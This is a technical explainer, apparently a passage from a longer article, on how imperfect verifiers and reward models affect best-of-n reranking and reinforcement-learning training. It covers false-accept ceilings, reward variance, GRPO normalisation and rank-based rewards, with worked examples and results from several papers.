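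Rejection sampling is less convenient, though, because someone has to choose the threshold, the samples are hard to draw in parallel, and the number of samples a prompt will need is known only on average. Its advantage can also disappear if the system must draw a fixed batch. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* compares batch versions of rejection sampling and best-of-n under a limit on how far the distribution of returned answers can move from the policy's. Rejection sampling was better suited to tight limits and best-of-n to loose ones.

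### False accepts set a ceiling

Many verifiers, such as unit tests, only accept or reject. For these, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula for the method that draws n candidates and submits a random accepted one. Let t and f be the shares of correct and wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. A single sample passes with probability a = tp + f(1 − p), and the chance of submitting a correct answer is

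(tp / a) · (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ).

The first factor, the precision of the accepted outputs, does not depend on the number of samples, n. The second, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one output, rises towards 1 as n grows. If the verifier accepts 90 percent of correct outputs (t = 0.9) and 10 percent of incorrect ones (f = 0.1), and 30 percent of outputs are correct (p = 0.3), success is 64 percent at n = 4 and can never exceed about 79 percent. Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, is 76 percent at n = 4 and 99.7 percent at n = 16.

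The formula also shows which errors are worth fixing at each budget.

| Verifier | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9, f = 0.1 | 27% | 64% | 79% | 79% |
| No false rejects (t = 1, f = 0.1) | 30% | 68% | 81% | 81% |
| Half the false accepts (t = 0.9, f = 0.05) | 27% | 68% | 88% | 89% |

With one sample, only false rejects matter, because no other candidate can replace a correct answer that the verifier rejects. False accepts matter far more when there are 16 samples. The same pattern appears on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. When an agent made one attempt per issue, filtering its patches with an LLM verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. The paper's planning method therefore set no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

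One common summary of a verifier's quality is t − f, known as Youden's index. It can't predict the ceiling alone. If nothing limits how far the returned answers may depart from the policy's usual ones, a result in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* implies that accepting only verified outputs raises accuracy by

p(1 − p)(t − f) / a.

The strict and lenient scorers above both have t − f = 0.5. But the strict one accepts 21 percent of all outputs and the lenient one 65 percent, so the gain is 51 percentage points with the strict scorer and 16 with the lenient one.

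Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this ceiling earlier, for unit tests, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They pointed out that if a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than the share of a weak model's passing solutions that are correct, the weak model can't catch up, however many solutions it samples. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, as the verifier, and much longer test suites to judge which solutions were actually correct. In one typical failure, a program that should have picked out the positive numbers in a list converted decimals to whole numbers first. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models had a larger share of incorrect programs among their passing solutions, and many of these models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even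 with unlimited samples.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that wrong programs from stronger models pass more often, which seems to contradict the previous finding. On HumanEval, 31 percent of GPT-4o's wrong programs pass the original tests, compared with 1.5 percent for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. The findings are compatible because the share of wrong programs that pass is a different rate from the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and 30 percent of its errors pass. Out of 100 programs, 90 correct ones and 3 wrong ones pass, so 3 percent of the passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 20 percent of the time and 5 percent of its errors pass, 20 correct programs and 4 wrong ones pass, so 17 percent of the passing programs are wrong.

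Submitting a wrong answer can also be worse than submitting none. In one case, Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for each of four models, even if computation was free. Their explanation is that the policy solves easy problems within a few attempts, so problems still unsolved after many attempts tend to be hard, and a solution that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

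When a scorer gives fine-grained scores, developers can either accept any answer above a threshold or take the one with the highest score. The highest-scoring answers may be correct more or less often than the average answer above the threshold. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested this with a combined score from Weaver, which pools many reward models and LLM judges. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for answers selected by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was correct only about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent when using a single judge call.

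Adding judges raises the ceiling only if it increases correct acceptances by a larger factor than wrong ones. On MATH-500, the judges' errors overlapped heavily, and a third of all wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine calls raised wrong acceptances by 5.2 percent and correct ones by only 2.6 percent, and the average ceiling stayed flat. On GPQA, the same change cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised correct ones by 7 percent, and success with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points.

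### Averages over prompts can mislead

Evaluations often pool outputs from many prompts. Recognising easy prompts then improves a scorer's results, though it doesn't help with reranking. On SWE-Bench Verified, the LLM patch verifier's ranking accuracy was 79 percent when outputs were pooled across issues and 75 percent within single issues. Part of the pooled figure came from the verifier giving higher average scores to issues that the agent solved more often.

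Estimating coverage from the policy's average accuracy causes a similar error. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 27 percent accuracy on a set of 128 MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96 percent of the time. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Scorers tend to be weakest on hard prompts. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) examined stored reward-model scores for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. On GPQA questions that Llama solved less than 20 percent of the time, nine reward models had ranking accuracies between 44 and 52 percent, about the same as guessing. On hard MATH500 problems, the best scorer, a process scorer, reached 76 percent, and the next best reached 60 percent.

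A stricter threshold is a poor fix for such scorers. When Bae set thresholds that let through 1 percent of wrong answers, the reward models accepted only 2 to 15 percent of the correct ones. In one test on hard MATH500 problems, with an average of two attempts per problem, a perfect verifier would have found correct answers to 25.6 percent of the problems. With the best process scorer, the 5 percent threshold gave correct answers to 12.6 percent of the problems and wrong answers to 7.2 percent. The 1 percent threshold gave correct answers to 3.5 percent and wrong answers to 1.5 percent. Tightening the threshold therefore raised precision from 64 to only 70 percent and cut the number of problems solved by almost three-quarters.

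### Why more samples can make the result worse

Extra samples do harm if some wrong outputs score above the correct ones. Suppose the policy is right 30 percent of the time and the scorer separates right from wrong perfectly, with one exception. Once in 1,000 samples, the policy produces a peculiar wrong answer that the scorer rates above everything else. The scorer still orders 99.9 percent of correct-wrong pairs properly. Best-of-n succeeds if the samples include a correct answer and no peculiar one, which has probability

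0.999ⁿ − 0.699ⁿ.

Best-of-n is right 98 percent of the time at n = 16, 90 percent at n = 100 and 37 percent at n = 1,000, and its accuracy approaches zero as n grows. The ROC curve has a slope of zero at the origin, so it isn't concave. Dorner and colleagues prove that on right-or-wrong tasks, best-of-n can get worse with more samples only if the ROC curve isn't concave. Rejection sampling with a threshold just low enough to accept the correct answers would be right 99.7 percent of the time here, using 3.3 samples on average.

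Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct output and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups' scores follow normal distributions and correct outputs have the higher mean. Best-of-n then improves at first. But if the wrong outputs' scores are more spread out, their maximum grows faster as n increases, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. The two maxima draw level at roughly

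n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ],

where μ_c and μ_w are the mean scores of correct and wrong outputs and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. With a difference in means of 1 and standard deviations of 1 for correct and 1.5 for wrong outputs, n* is about 7. If the wrong outputs' standard deviation is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000. The ranking accuracies in these two cases are 71 and 74 percent, which gives little warning of the difference. The formula is only a first approximation, and n* is not the exact best value of n.

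The opposite pattern is also possible. If a scorer orders most pairs wrongly but gives its very highest scores to correct outputs, best-of-2 is worse than a single sample, but best-of-n is excellent at large n.

In practice, nobody knows which outputs are correct when choosing one. Yano and colleagues suggest fitting two overlapping normal distributions to the unlabelled scores, treating the one with the higher mean as the correct outputs, and stopping before the estimated n*. This rule would swap the two groups on a prompt where the wrong outputs score higher on average.

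### How far to trust an imperfect scorer

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis from right-or-wrong tasks to graded rewards, using two quantities. The first, ε², is the mean squared difference between the score and the true reward over the policy's own outputs. The second is a coverage coefficient C, which compares the policy π with a better target policy π*. C is the average of π*(y|x)/π(y|x) over the target's outputs, so it is large if the target often produces outputs that π rarely does. If the target gives only the policy's correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the policy, C equals 1/p.

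Regret here is the target's average true reward minus that of the reranking method. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-n by

C/n + √(n · ε²),

once n is large enough compared with C. The first term shrinks because more samples are more likely to include a good output. The second grows because best-of-n can make any output up to n times more probable than it was under the policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average scoring error among selected outputs can then be as large as √(n · ε²), but no larger. In the example of the peculiar wrong answer, ε² is about 0.001 if correct answers score just under 1, the peculiar one scores 1 and the rest score 0. At n = 1,000 the second term reaches 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, in keeping with the fall to 37 percent.

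Balancing the two terms gives a regret of order (C · ε²)^(1/3). No method can guarantee regret below order (C · ε²)^(1/2). If C · ε² is 0.001, these two values are 0.1 and about 0.03. Best-of-n comes close to the lower one only under a stronger condition, that the target does not raise any output's probability by a very large factor.

These bounds describe the worst case for a given ε², and an actual reranker may do much better. For example, applying an increasing function to the scores can make ε² much larger without changing which outputs best-of-n picks.

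Best-of-n has one setting, n, which controls both how widely it searches and how heavily it relies on the scorer. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to return each output with probability

π(y|x) · max(0, (score(y) − λ) / β),

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm draws n samples, uses them to estimate λ, and then accepts each sample with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns an extra sample. An output's probability can rise only by a limited factor, which depends on β and does not grow with n. With a well-chosen β, the regret has the best possible order, and extra samples can't push the result below the guarantee.

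Unlike best-of-n, the pessimistic method uses the spacing between scores. In the running example, suppose correct answers score 0.99, the peculiar wrong answer scores 1 and all others score 0. Best-of-n returns the peculiar answer whenever it is among the samples, because 1 is higher than 0.99. With β = 0.2, the pessimistic method multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 3.32 and that of the peculiar one by 3.37, so correct answers make up 99.7 percent of its target distribution.

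Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the pessimistic method at n = 8,192, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, best-of-n was 5.6 percent less accurate than the policy's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method was 0.9 percent more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1 percent and the pessimistic method 12.4 percent. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error, even though they used the best β for each case. They suspect that right-or-wrong tasks favour best-of-n because the stronger condition it needs is no stricter than the ordinary one on such tasks.

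With an exact but resource-intensive check, reranking can succeed even when the scorer's first choice is wrong. The algorithm of Dughmi and colleagues verifies the top-ranked candidates until one passes, so each peculiar wrong answer would use up one check. On problems where at least one sampled candidate was correct, their algorithm always found a correct answer, while using the best fixed budget with the same average resources found one in 74.4 percent of trials on competition maths and 88 percent on programming. The scores still have to be informative about correctness, however. Dughmi and colleagues prove that without some assumption linking scores to correctness, any method can be forced to use far more resources than a method designed with the link known.

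## Why can a perfectly accurate scorer teach slowly?

A scorer that ranks every pair of outputs correctly is the best possible scorer for best-of-n, as Razin and colleagues prove. Among any n outputs sampled from the policy, it gives its highest score to the one with the highest true reward, so no other scorer can pick a better one. This holds for every set of samples, so it also holds on average, for any policy, any n and any spacing of the scores.

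Training has no such guarantee. Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate scorer can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, because the scorer may give almost equal scores to all the outputs the policy usually produces.

### Small gaps mean small gradients

A language model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The consequence for training is easiest to see in a tabular policy, the simplified kind from earlier in which each output's own logit changes at the rate π(y) × A(y). The squared length of the gradient is then

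Σ π(y)² · A(y)² ≤ Σ π(y) · A(y)² = Var[s].

The inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1. The gradient is therefore never longer than the standard deviation of the scores. If the outputs the policy is likely to produce all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, even if they are all bad.

In the earlier example of two equally common answers, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 raise the better answer's logit at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 raise it at a rate of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which is 40 times slower.

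The variance can also be low because good outputs are rare. If one output in 10,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the variance is about 0.0001, and the good output's logit rises at a rate of only 0.0001. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to imitate a given output, would raise the same logit at a rate of 1 − π(y), or almost 1.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar bound for real language models, which produce text token by token. For a single prompt,

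length of gradient ≤ 6 · L · J · SD(s)^(2/3),

where L is the maximum output length in tokens and J measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the model's parameters. A matching result covers PPO.

They also found the problem in practice, in three of the seven datasets of GRUE, a text-generation benchmark. For many prompts in these datasets, the starting model's outputs all scored about equally badly, and reinforcement learning did little to improve them. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and rewarding randomness did not solve the problem. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1 percent of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small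 by current standards.

### Three theorems about training time

A small gradient at the start does not by itself prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out in their 2025 paper by showing that the higher derivatives of the training objective are small as well. Their first theorem gives a minimum time for raising the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount:

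time ≥ K / (average reward variance)^(1/3).

The variance is computed over the starting policy's outputs for each prompt, then averaged over the training prompts. K depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the output length and the quantity J above. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The theorem applies to token-by-token policies and to gains in any reward, including the true reward. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps.

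The argument has a gap because J can change as a neural network trains, and a large increase could make up for low variance. Razin and colleagues address this with experiments, in which variance still predicted how quickly the scores rose.

The bound also implies only that training is slow when reward variance is low, not that it is fast when variance is high. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* simulates the stall around a mediocre output mentioned earlier, using outputs with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. Changing the mediocre output's score from 0.8 to −1 removes the stall. If the starting probabilities are 1 percent for the best output, 20 percent for the mediocre one and 79 percent for the rest, this change cuts the reward variance from 0.54 to 0.04, yet the policy reaches the best output much sooner.

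The second theorem compares two scorers on a tabular policy. One ranks all outputs correctly, but its scores all lie within a range of width 1/T. Their standard deviation is therefore at most 1/T, and the training time needed to reach the desired gain grows at least in proportion to T. Since T can be as large as we like, training with this scorer can be arbitrarily slow.

The other scorer gives a score of 1 to a single good output, y\*, and ranks all other outputs in exactly the wrong order. If there are 1,000 possible outputs, it ranks at most 0.2 percent of pairs correctly. But it scores all the other outputs below y\*'s starting probability, π(y\*). The average score is at least π(y\*), because y\* alone contributes π(y\*) times 1. Only y\* therefore scores above average, and training moves probability to it from all the other outputs. If the KL penalty is small enough, the time needed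 is at most proportional to 1/π(y\*).

That second scorer is better at reranking than its accuracy suggests. If y\* has a probability of 10 percent, best-of-16 returns it 81 percent of the time and the worst sampled output otherwise. Best-of-2 returns it only 19 percent of the time. The first scorer shows the difference between reranking and training more clearly, because it is ideal for best-of-n and nearly useless for training.

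The theorem's general form covers almost any pair of accuracies, so at nearly every level of accuracy some scorers teach quickly and others slowly. It therefore doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

The third theorem shows that the better scorer can depend on the starting policy. Suppose a problem has one good algebraic solution and one good geometric solution. Scorer A gives 1 to the algebraic solution and −1 to everything else, while scorer B does the same for the geometric one. If a policy writes the algebraic solution 20 percent of the time and the geometric one 0.01 percent of the time, A's reward variance is 0.64 and B's is 0.0004, so the policy learns quickly from A and very slowly from B. The reverse holds for a policy with the opposite frequencies, even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

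Reranking with B would also fail for the first policy, because sixteen samples would almost never include the geometric solution. But any perfectly accurate scorer is optimal for best-of-n whatever the policy, while no single scorer is best for training every policy.

The second and third theorems both assume a tabular policy, exact gradients and tiny steps. In a real network, making one output more likely also changes the probability of similar outputs, including those for other prompts. Both theorems prove only that such scorers exist, not how often developers encounter them.

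### The main experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute, so they used ArmoRM, a public reward model, in place of human judgement. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model they had first fine-tuned on demonstrations. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with ranked responses.

The researchers trained five scorers on preferences that ArmoRM had labelled. These scorers differed in the share of training prompts that came with pairs of the policy's own outputs instead of UltraFeedback's responses. The sixth scorer was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This kept every ranking within a prompt correct but almost removed the gaps between scores on those prompts.

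| Scorer | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained the policy with each scorer, using RLOO with two outputs per prompt. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the scorer's own score and at 0.83 with the rise in true reward. On-policy accuracy correlated at −0.28 with the rise in true reward. The best predictor of that rise was the average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of output, which correlated at 0.94.

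The perfectly accurate scorer with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate scorers did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained scorers raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. That scorer separates outputs for the same prompt more widely than the true reward does.

That advantage did not last, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect scorers and sometimes began to fall. Policies trained with the accurate scorers also reached any given level of true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. This fits the earlier result that the gain for a small, fixed KL divergence depends on a scorer's correlation with the true reward and not on the size of the gaps between its scores.

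The correlations are less reliable than they look because they come from only six scorers. Variance and on-policy accuracy rise together among the five trained scorers, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. Only the sixth scorer, which is artificial, separates them, and it accounts for much of the negative correlation with accuracy. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation with accuracy need not be negative in other sets of scorers.

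Their repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B also gave weaker results. The table shows correlations after one epoch.

| Setting | Variance and own score | Variance and true reward | On-policy accuracy and true reward | Variance plus accuracy and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the scorers' training data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
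| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Variance predicted well how fast the policy raised the score it was training on. It predicted the true reward much less well unless the researchers combined it with accuracy. In the third setting even the combination did badly, but the five trained scorers there had very similar variances, so differences in variance could explain little.

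*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same group, compared more scorers, using each of 13 to train four policies. It also tried a version of ranking accuracy that doesn't count a wrongly ordered pair as an error if the worse output still scores below the policy's average, since training would make that output less likely anyway. This version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version had a correlation with that gain above 0.4 in the main experiments, and some correlations were negative.

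### Public scorers

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. The gains in true reward for three of these policies are below. The researchers had fine-tuned the first two themselves.

| Scorer | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
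| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each of the smaller policies had a different best scorer, as the third theorem allows, though the lead on Pythia-1B was within the margin of error. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best on all three larger policies, which had about 3 billion parameters each, though one of its leads was negligible.

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. On Pythia-1B, that score rose by 0.474, compared with 0.322 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B. But RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate on the policy's outputs, at 64 percent compared with 70 percent, and it gave the smallest gain in true reward. High variance helped the policy learn to produce outputs that RM-Gemma-2B scored highly, but these were often not the outputs that ArmoRM scored highly.

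### Is low variance only a matter of units?

Developers can multiply scores by any number, and optimisers rescale training steps anyway. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. If every score is ten times smaller, Adam takes steps of almost the same size. The KL penalty becomes ten times stronger relative to the scores, but developers can adjust its weight.

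However, Adam can't correct for differences between prompts. Razin, Zhou and colleagues point out that it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and prompts with low variance still contribute very little to that gradient.

The variances in the main experiment do not reflect overall scale either, because Razin and colleagues first divided each scorer's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts. This made every scorer's total variance 1, split between variance within prompts (differences between outputs for the same prompt) and variance between the prompts' average scores. A reward variance of 0.630 therefore means that 63 percent of the total is within prompts. For ArmoRM the figure is 26 percent. The policy learns nothing from differences between prompts, because the baseline removes them.

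GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, so rescaling all the rewards on a single prompt doesn't change the advantages. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes this division as an adaptive step size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows the effect in practice with agents that earned an extra reward for predicting their next observation. Varying this reward's weight tenfold had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting.

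The objection is right about the artificial scorer in the main experiment. Multiplying all scores for a prompt by 0.001 changes only the units, and GRPO would almost completely undo the change because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The policy should then learn as it would from the true reward. Razin and colleagues ran this scorer only with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

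They repeated the Pythia-1B experiment with a second normalisation, which gave all scorers the same average variance within prompts. The original variances still correlated with the rise in the scorers' own scores (0.94) and with the rise in true reward (0.28). The first theorem can't explain these correlations, because it now gives every scorer the same minimum time. Part of the explanation may be that the artificial scorer still gave almost no signal on half of the prompts.

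The researchers also repeated the test of public scorers with GRPO. RM-Gemma-2B again produced the largest rise in its own score on all three policies, and on Pythia-1B it again raised the true reward less than GRM-Gemma-2-2B did (0.080 versus 0.131). If these runs also used two outputs per prompt, the size of the gaps between RM-Gemma-2B's scores can't explain why its own score rose the most, because GRPO would have turned any gap into advantages of 1 and −1. This scorer's preferences may have been easier for the policies to learn.

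### What rescaling can't fix

Rescaling can't help when the gaps are small compared with the scorer's errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as a true value plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on two prompts, while the true values have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the first and 0.01 on the second. The noise has the same small effect on both prompts until GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, which changes the noise's standard deviation to 0.24 on the first and 0.995 on the second. The second prompt then affects the policy as much as the first, but almost entirely at random.

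The paper tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division. With a learned reward model, removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4o, from 48.7 to 52.6 percent. The division made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards on maths problems, where the scores contain no noise of this kind.

Razin and colleagues warn for a similar reason against simply scaling up the rewards. Doing so did not change the main trends in their preliminary experiments. The warning matters when the scores are noisy, or when one prompt's errors interfere with another prompt's signal. Sampling noise alone would not justify it, because for a single prompt with exact scores, scaling enlarges the useful part of the gradient and its sampling error equally.

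Other parts of the training objective stay the same size when the gaps shrink. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, sorted training prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradients from each. The gradient from the rewards grew steadily with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which encourages varied outputs, was the same size in every group. These two terms therefore made up much of the update on low-variance prompts. Neither depends on the content of the prompt, and the researchers argue that they push the model towards stock reasoning that looks varied but is much the same for every problem.

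Learning is also slow when correct outputs are rare. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, the average push towards correct outputs is proportional to p(1 − p). Dividing by the exact standard deviation of the rewards makes it proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A prompt with a 50 percent success rate then gets about 5 times the push of one with a 1 percent success rate, instead of about 25 times. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes the same effect as a change of objective, in which GRPO maximises an increasing function of the success rate instead of the rate itself.

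So even with GRPO, low variance slows learning here. *MMR1* (2025) argues more generally that higher reward variance on a prompt guarantees a larger expected improvement under GRPO. That fits right-or-wrong rewards, but it can't be true when the variance differs only because the rewards use different units, since GRPO then computes the same advantages.

GRPO has to estimate the standard deviation from a small group of outputs. If one output in 10,000 is correct, dividing by the true standard deviation would multiply a correct output's advantage by 100. In a group of sixteen with one correct output, dividing by the group's estimate raises that output's advantage from 0.94 to 3.87, about fourfold. Only 0.16 percent of groups that size would contain a correct output.

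*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise the variance directly. The method changes the scores for each prompt to make their variance as large as possible without reversing the order of any two outputs, changing the average or leaving the allowed range. The new scores sit at the two ends of the range, with at most one level in between. For example, if five equally likely outputs score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new scores are 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the variance rises from 0.08 to 0.20.

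Yang and colleagues report that this makes GRPO training faster. But if GRPO then divides by the standard deviation as usual, the higher variance can't itself explain the speedup. The method also changes the relative spacing of the scores. In the example, the best output's advantage falls from 1.41 to 1.12, and the second-best output's rises from 0.71 to 1.12. This may help if the scorer's fine distinctions between top outputs are unreliable. It would harm best-of-n, because the two best outputs now tie.

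### Groups with identical scores

When all the outputs in a group have the same score, their advantages are zero and no rescaling can help. With a right-or-wrong checker, the chance that sixteen outputs all get the same verdict is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶.

At a success rate of 50 percent, all 16 outputs in a group get the same verdict about once in 33,000 groups. At 5 or 95 percent, this happens in 44 percent of groups, and at 1 or 99 percent, in 85 percent. A perfect checker can therefore leave most groups without a training signal if the prompts are too hard or too easy for the policy. Identical verdicts from a perfect checker don't hurt reranking, because the outputs are then all correct or all wrong, and choosing a different one wouldn't change the result.

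Many developers remove these groups before each update. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a language model to check solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and discards groups in which all the rewards are equal. Such groups add nothing to the reward gradient but still take up space in the batch. If, for 60 of 100 prompts, all the outputs get the same reward, the average reward gradient over the batch is only 40 percent as large as the average over the other 40 prompts. The KL penalty, if there is one, also still acts on those 60. Filtering solves both problems, but it can't recover the computation used to generate the discarded outputs.

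A learned scorer rarely gives exactly equal scores, so this filter would miss many uninformative groups. Sixteen correct solutions might score between 0.93 and 0.95, and GRPO would scale up those small differences until they counted as much as the difference between right and wrong answers to other prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore rank prompts by the variance of their scores and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. With variances of 0.25, 0.16, 0.05 and 0.04 and a share of 80 percent, they would keep the first two prompts. Their method improved results in planning, maths, web navigation and programming, but it can't distinguish useful variance from noise, so it may also keep prompts on which the scorer is erratic.

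Finer scores can prevent some ties. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a scorer that only accepts or rejects a generated image with one that reports the share of the prompt's requirements the image meets. A rejection is often enough at inference time, when the system only needs to know whether to edit the image again. But if four images in training met four, three, two and one of five requirements, the first scorer would reject them all, leaving the policy with nothing to learn from. The finer scorer would give them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

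## Can a scorer that only ranks well be made to teach?

Best-of-n selects the same output if the gaps between scores change but their order doesn't. Developers can therefore keep a scorer's order and replace its gaps with ones that suit training. They can use ranks as rewards, reshape the ranks with a curve, train the policy to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, or set a score threshold and fine-tune on the outputs that pass it.

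### Ranks as rewards

An output's quantile u is the share of the policy's outputs that score no higher. If no two outputs tie, the quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, since a tenth of the outputs are always in the top tenth. Their variance is then 1/12, about 0.083, however close together the raw scores are. With the quantile as the reward, a perfectly accurate scorer whose raw scores all lie between 0.500 and 0.501 has the same reward variance as any other scorer without ties. The minimum training time that Razin and colleagues derived therefore no longer grows without limit as the raw scores get closer together.

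GRPO's standardisation also removes differences in overall scale, but it keeps the relative gaps between scores, while ranks make those gaps equal. Equalising the gaps can help or harm. In the earlier example, scorer C gave 0, 0.98, 0.99 and 1 to outputs worth 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Using ranks instead raises its correlation with the true reward from 0.66 to 0.98, and its gain at a KL divergence of 0.01 from 0.035 to 0.052. Scorer B put the middle two outputs in the wrong order but gave them fairly close scores, 0.6 and 0.4. Ranks widen that mistaken gap, and B's gain falls from 0.046 to 0.043.

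Converting a right-or-wrong checker's scores to ranks only changes their scale. If ties count half, a correct output's quantile is always 0.5 above a wrong one's. Ranks also don't help when good outputs are rare. If one output in 10,000 is correct, its advantage under a quantile reward is 0.5, but in a tabular policy its logit rises at a rate of only 0.00005.

Developers estimate the quantiles from samples. *InfAlign* draws 100 outputs per prompt from the starting policy before training. Its bound gives a 95 percent chance that every estimated quantile for a prompt is within 0.14 of the true one. A drawback of ranking against the starting policy is that the trained policy's outputs bunch near the top as it improves. Once the trained policy is as good as best-of-16 sampling from the starting policy, the variance of its outputs' quantiles is 0.003, about 27 times less than at the start.

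Ranking the outputs within each new group avoids this. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) changed only the advantages in GRPO, giving the best output in a group 2, the worst −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using groups of eight outputs and public reward models. GPT-5 compared these policies with GRPO policies trained for the same number of steps. With the largest model, the rank-trained policy won 52 to 61 percent of comparisons on summaries and 46 to 59 percent on chat, depending on the training step and sampling temperature. Training on ranks also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

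Some of that lead may come from larger updates. With groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under this scheme and 1 under GRPO. KL divergence also grew faster under this scheme, so its policy had moved further after the same number of steps. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would be a fairer test of the ranks themselves.

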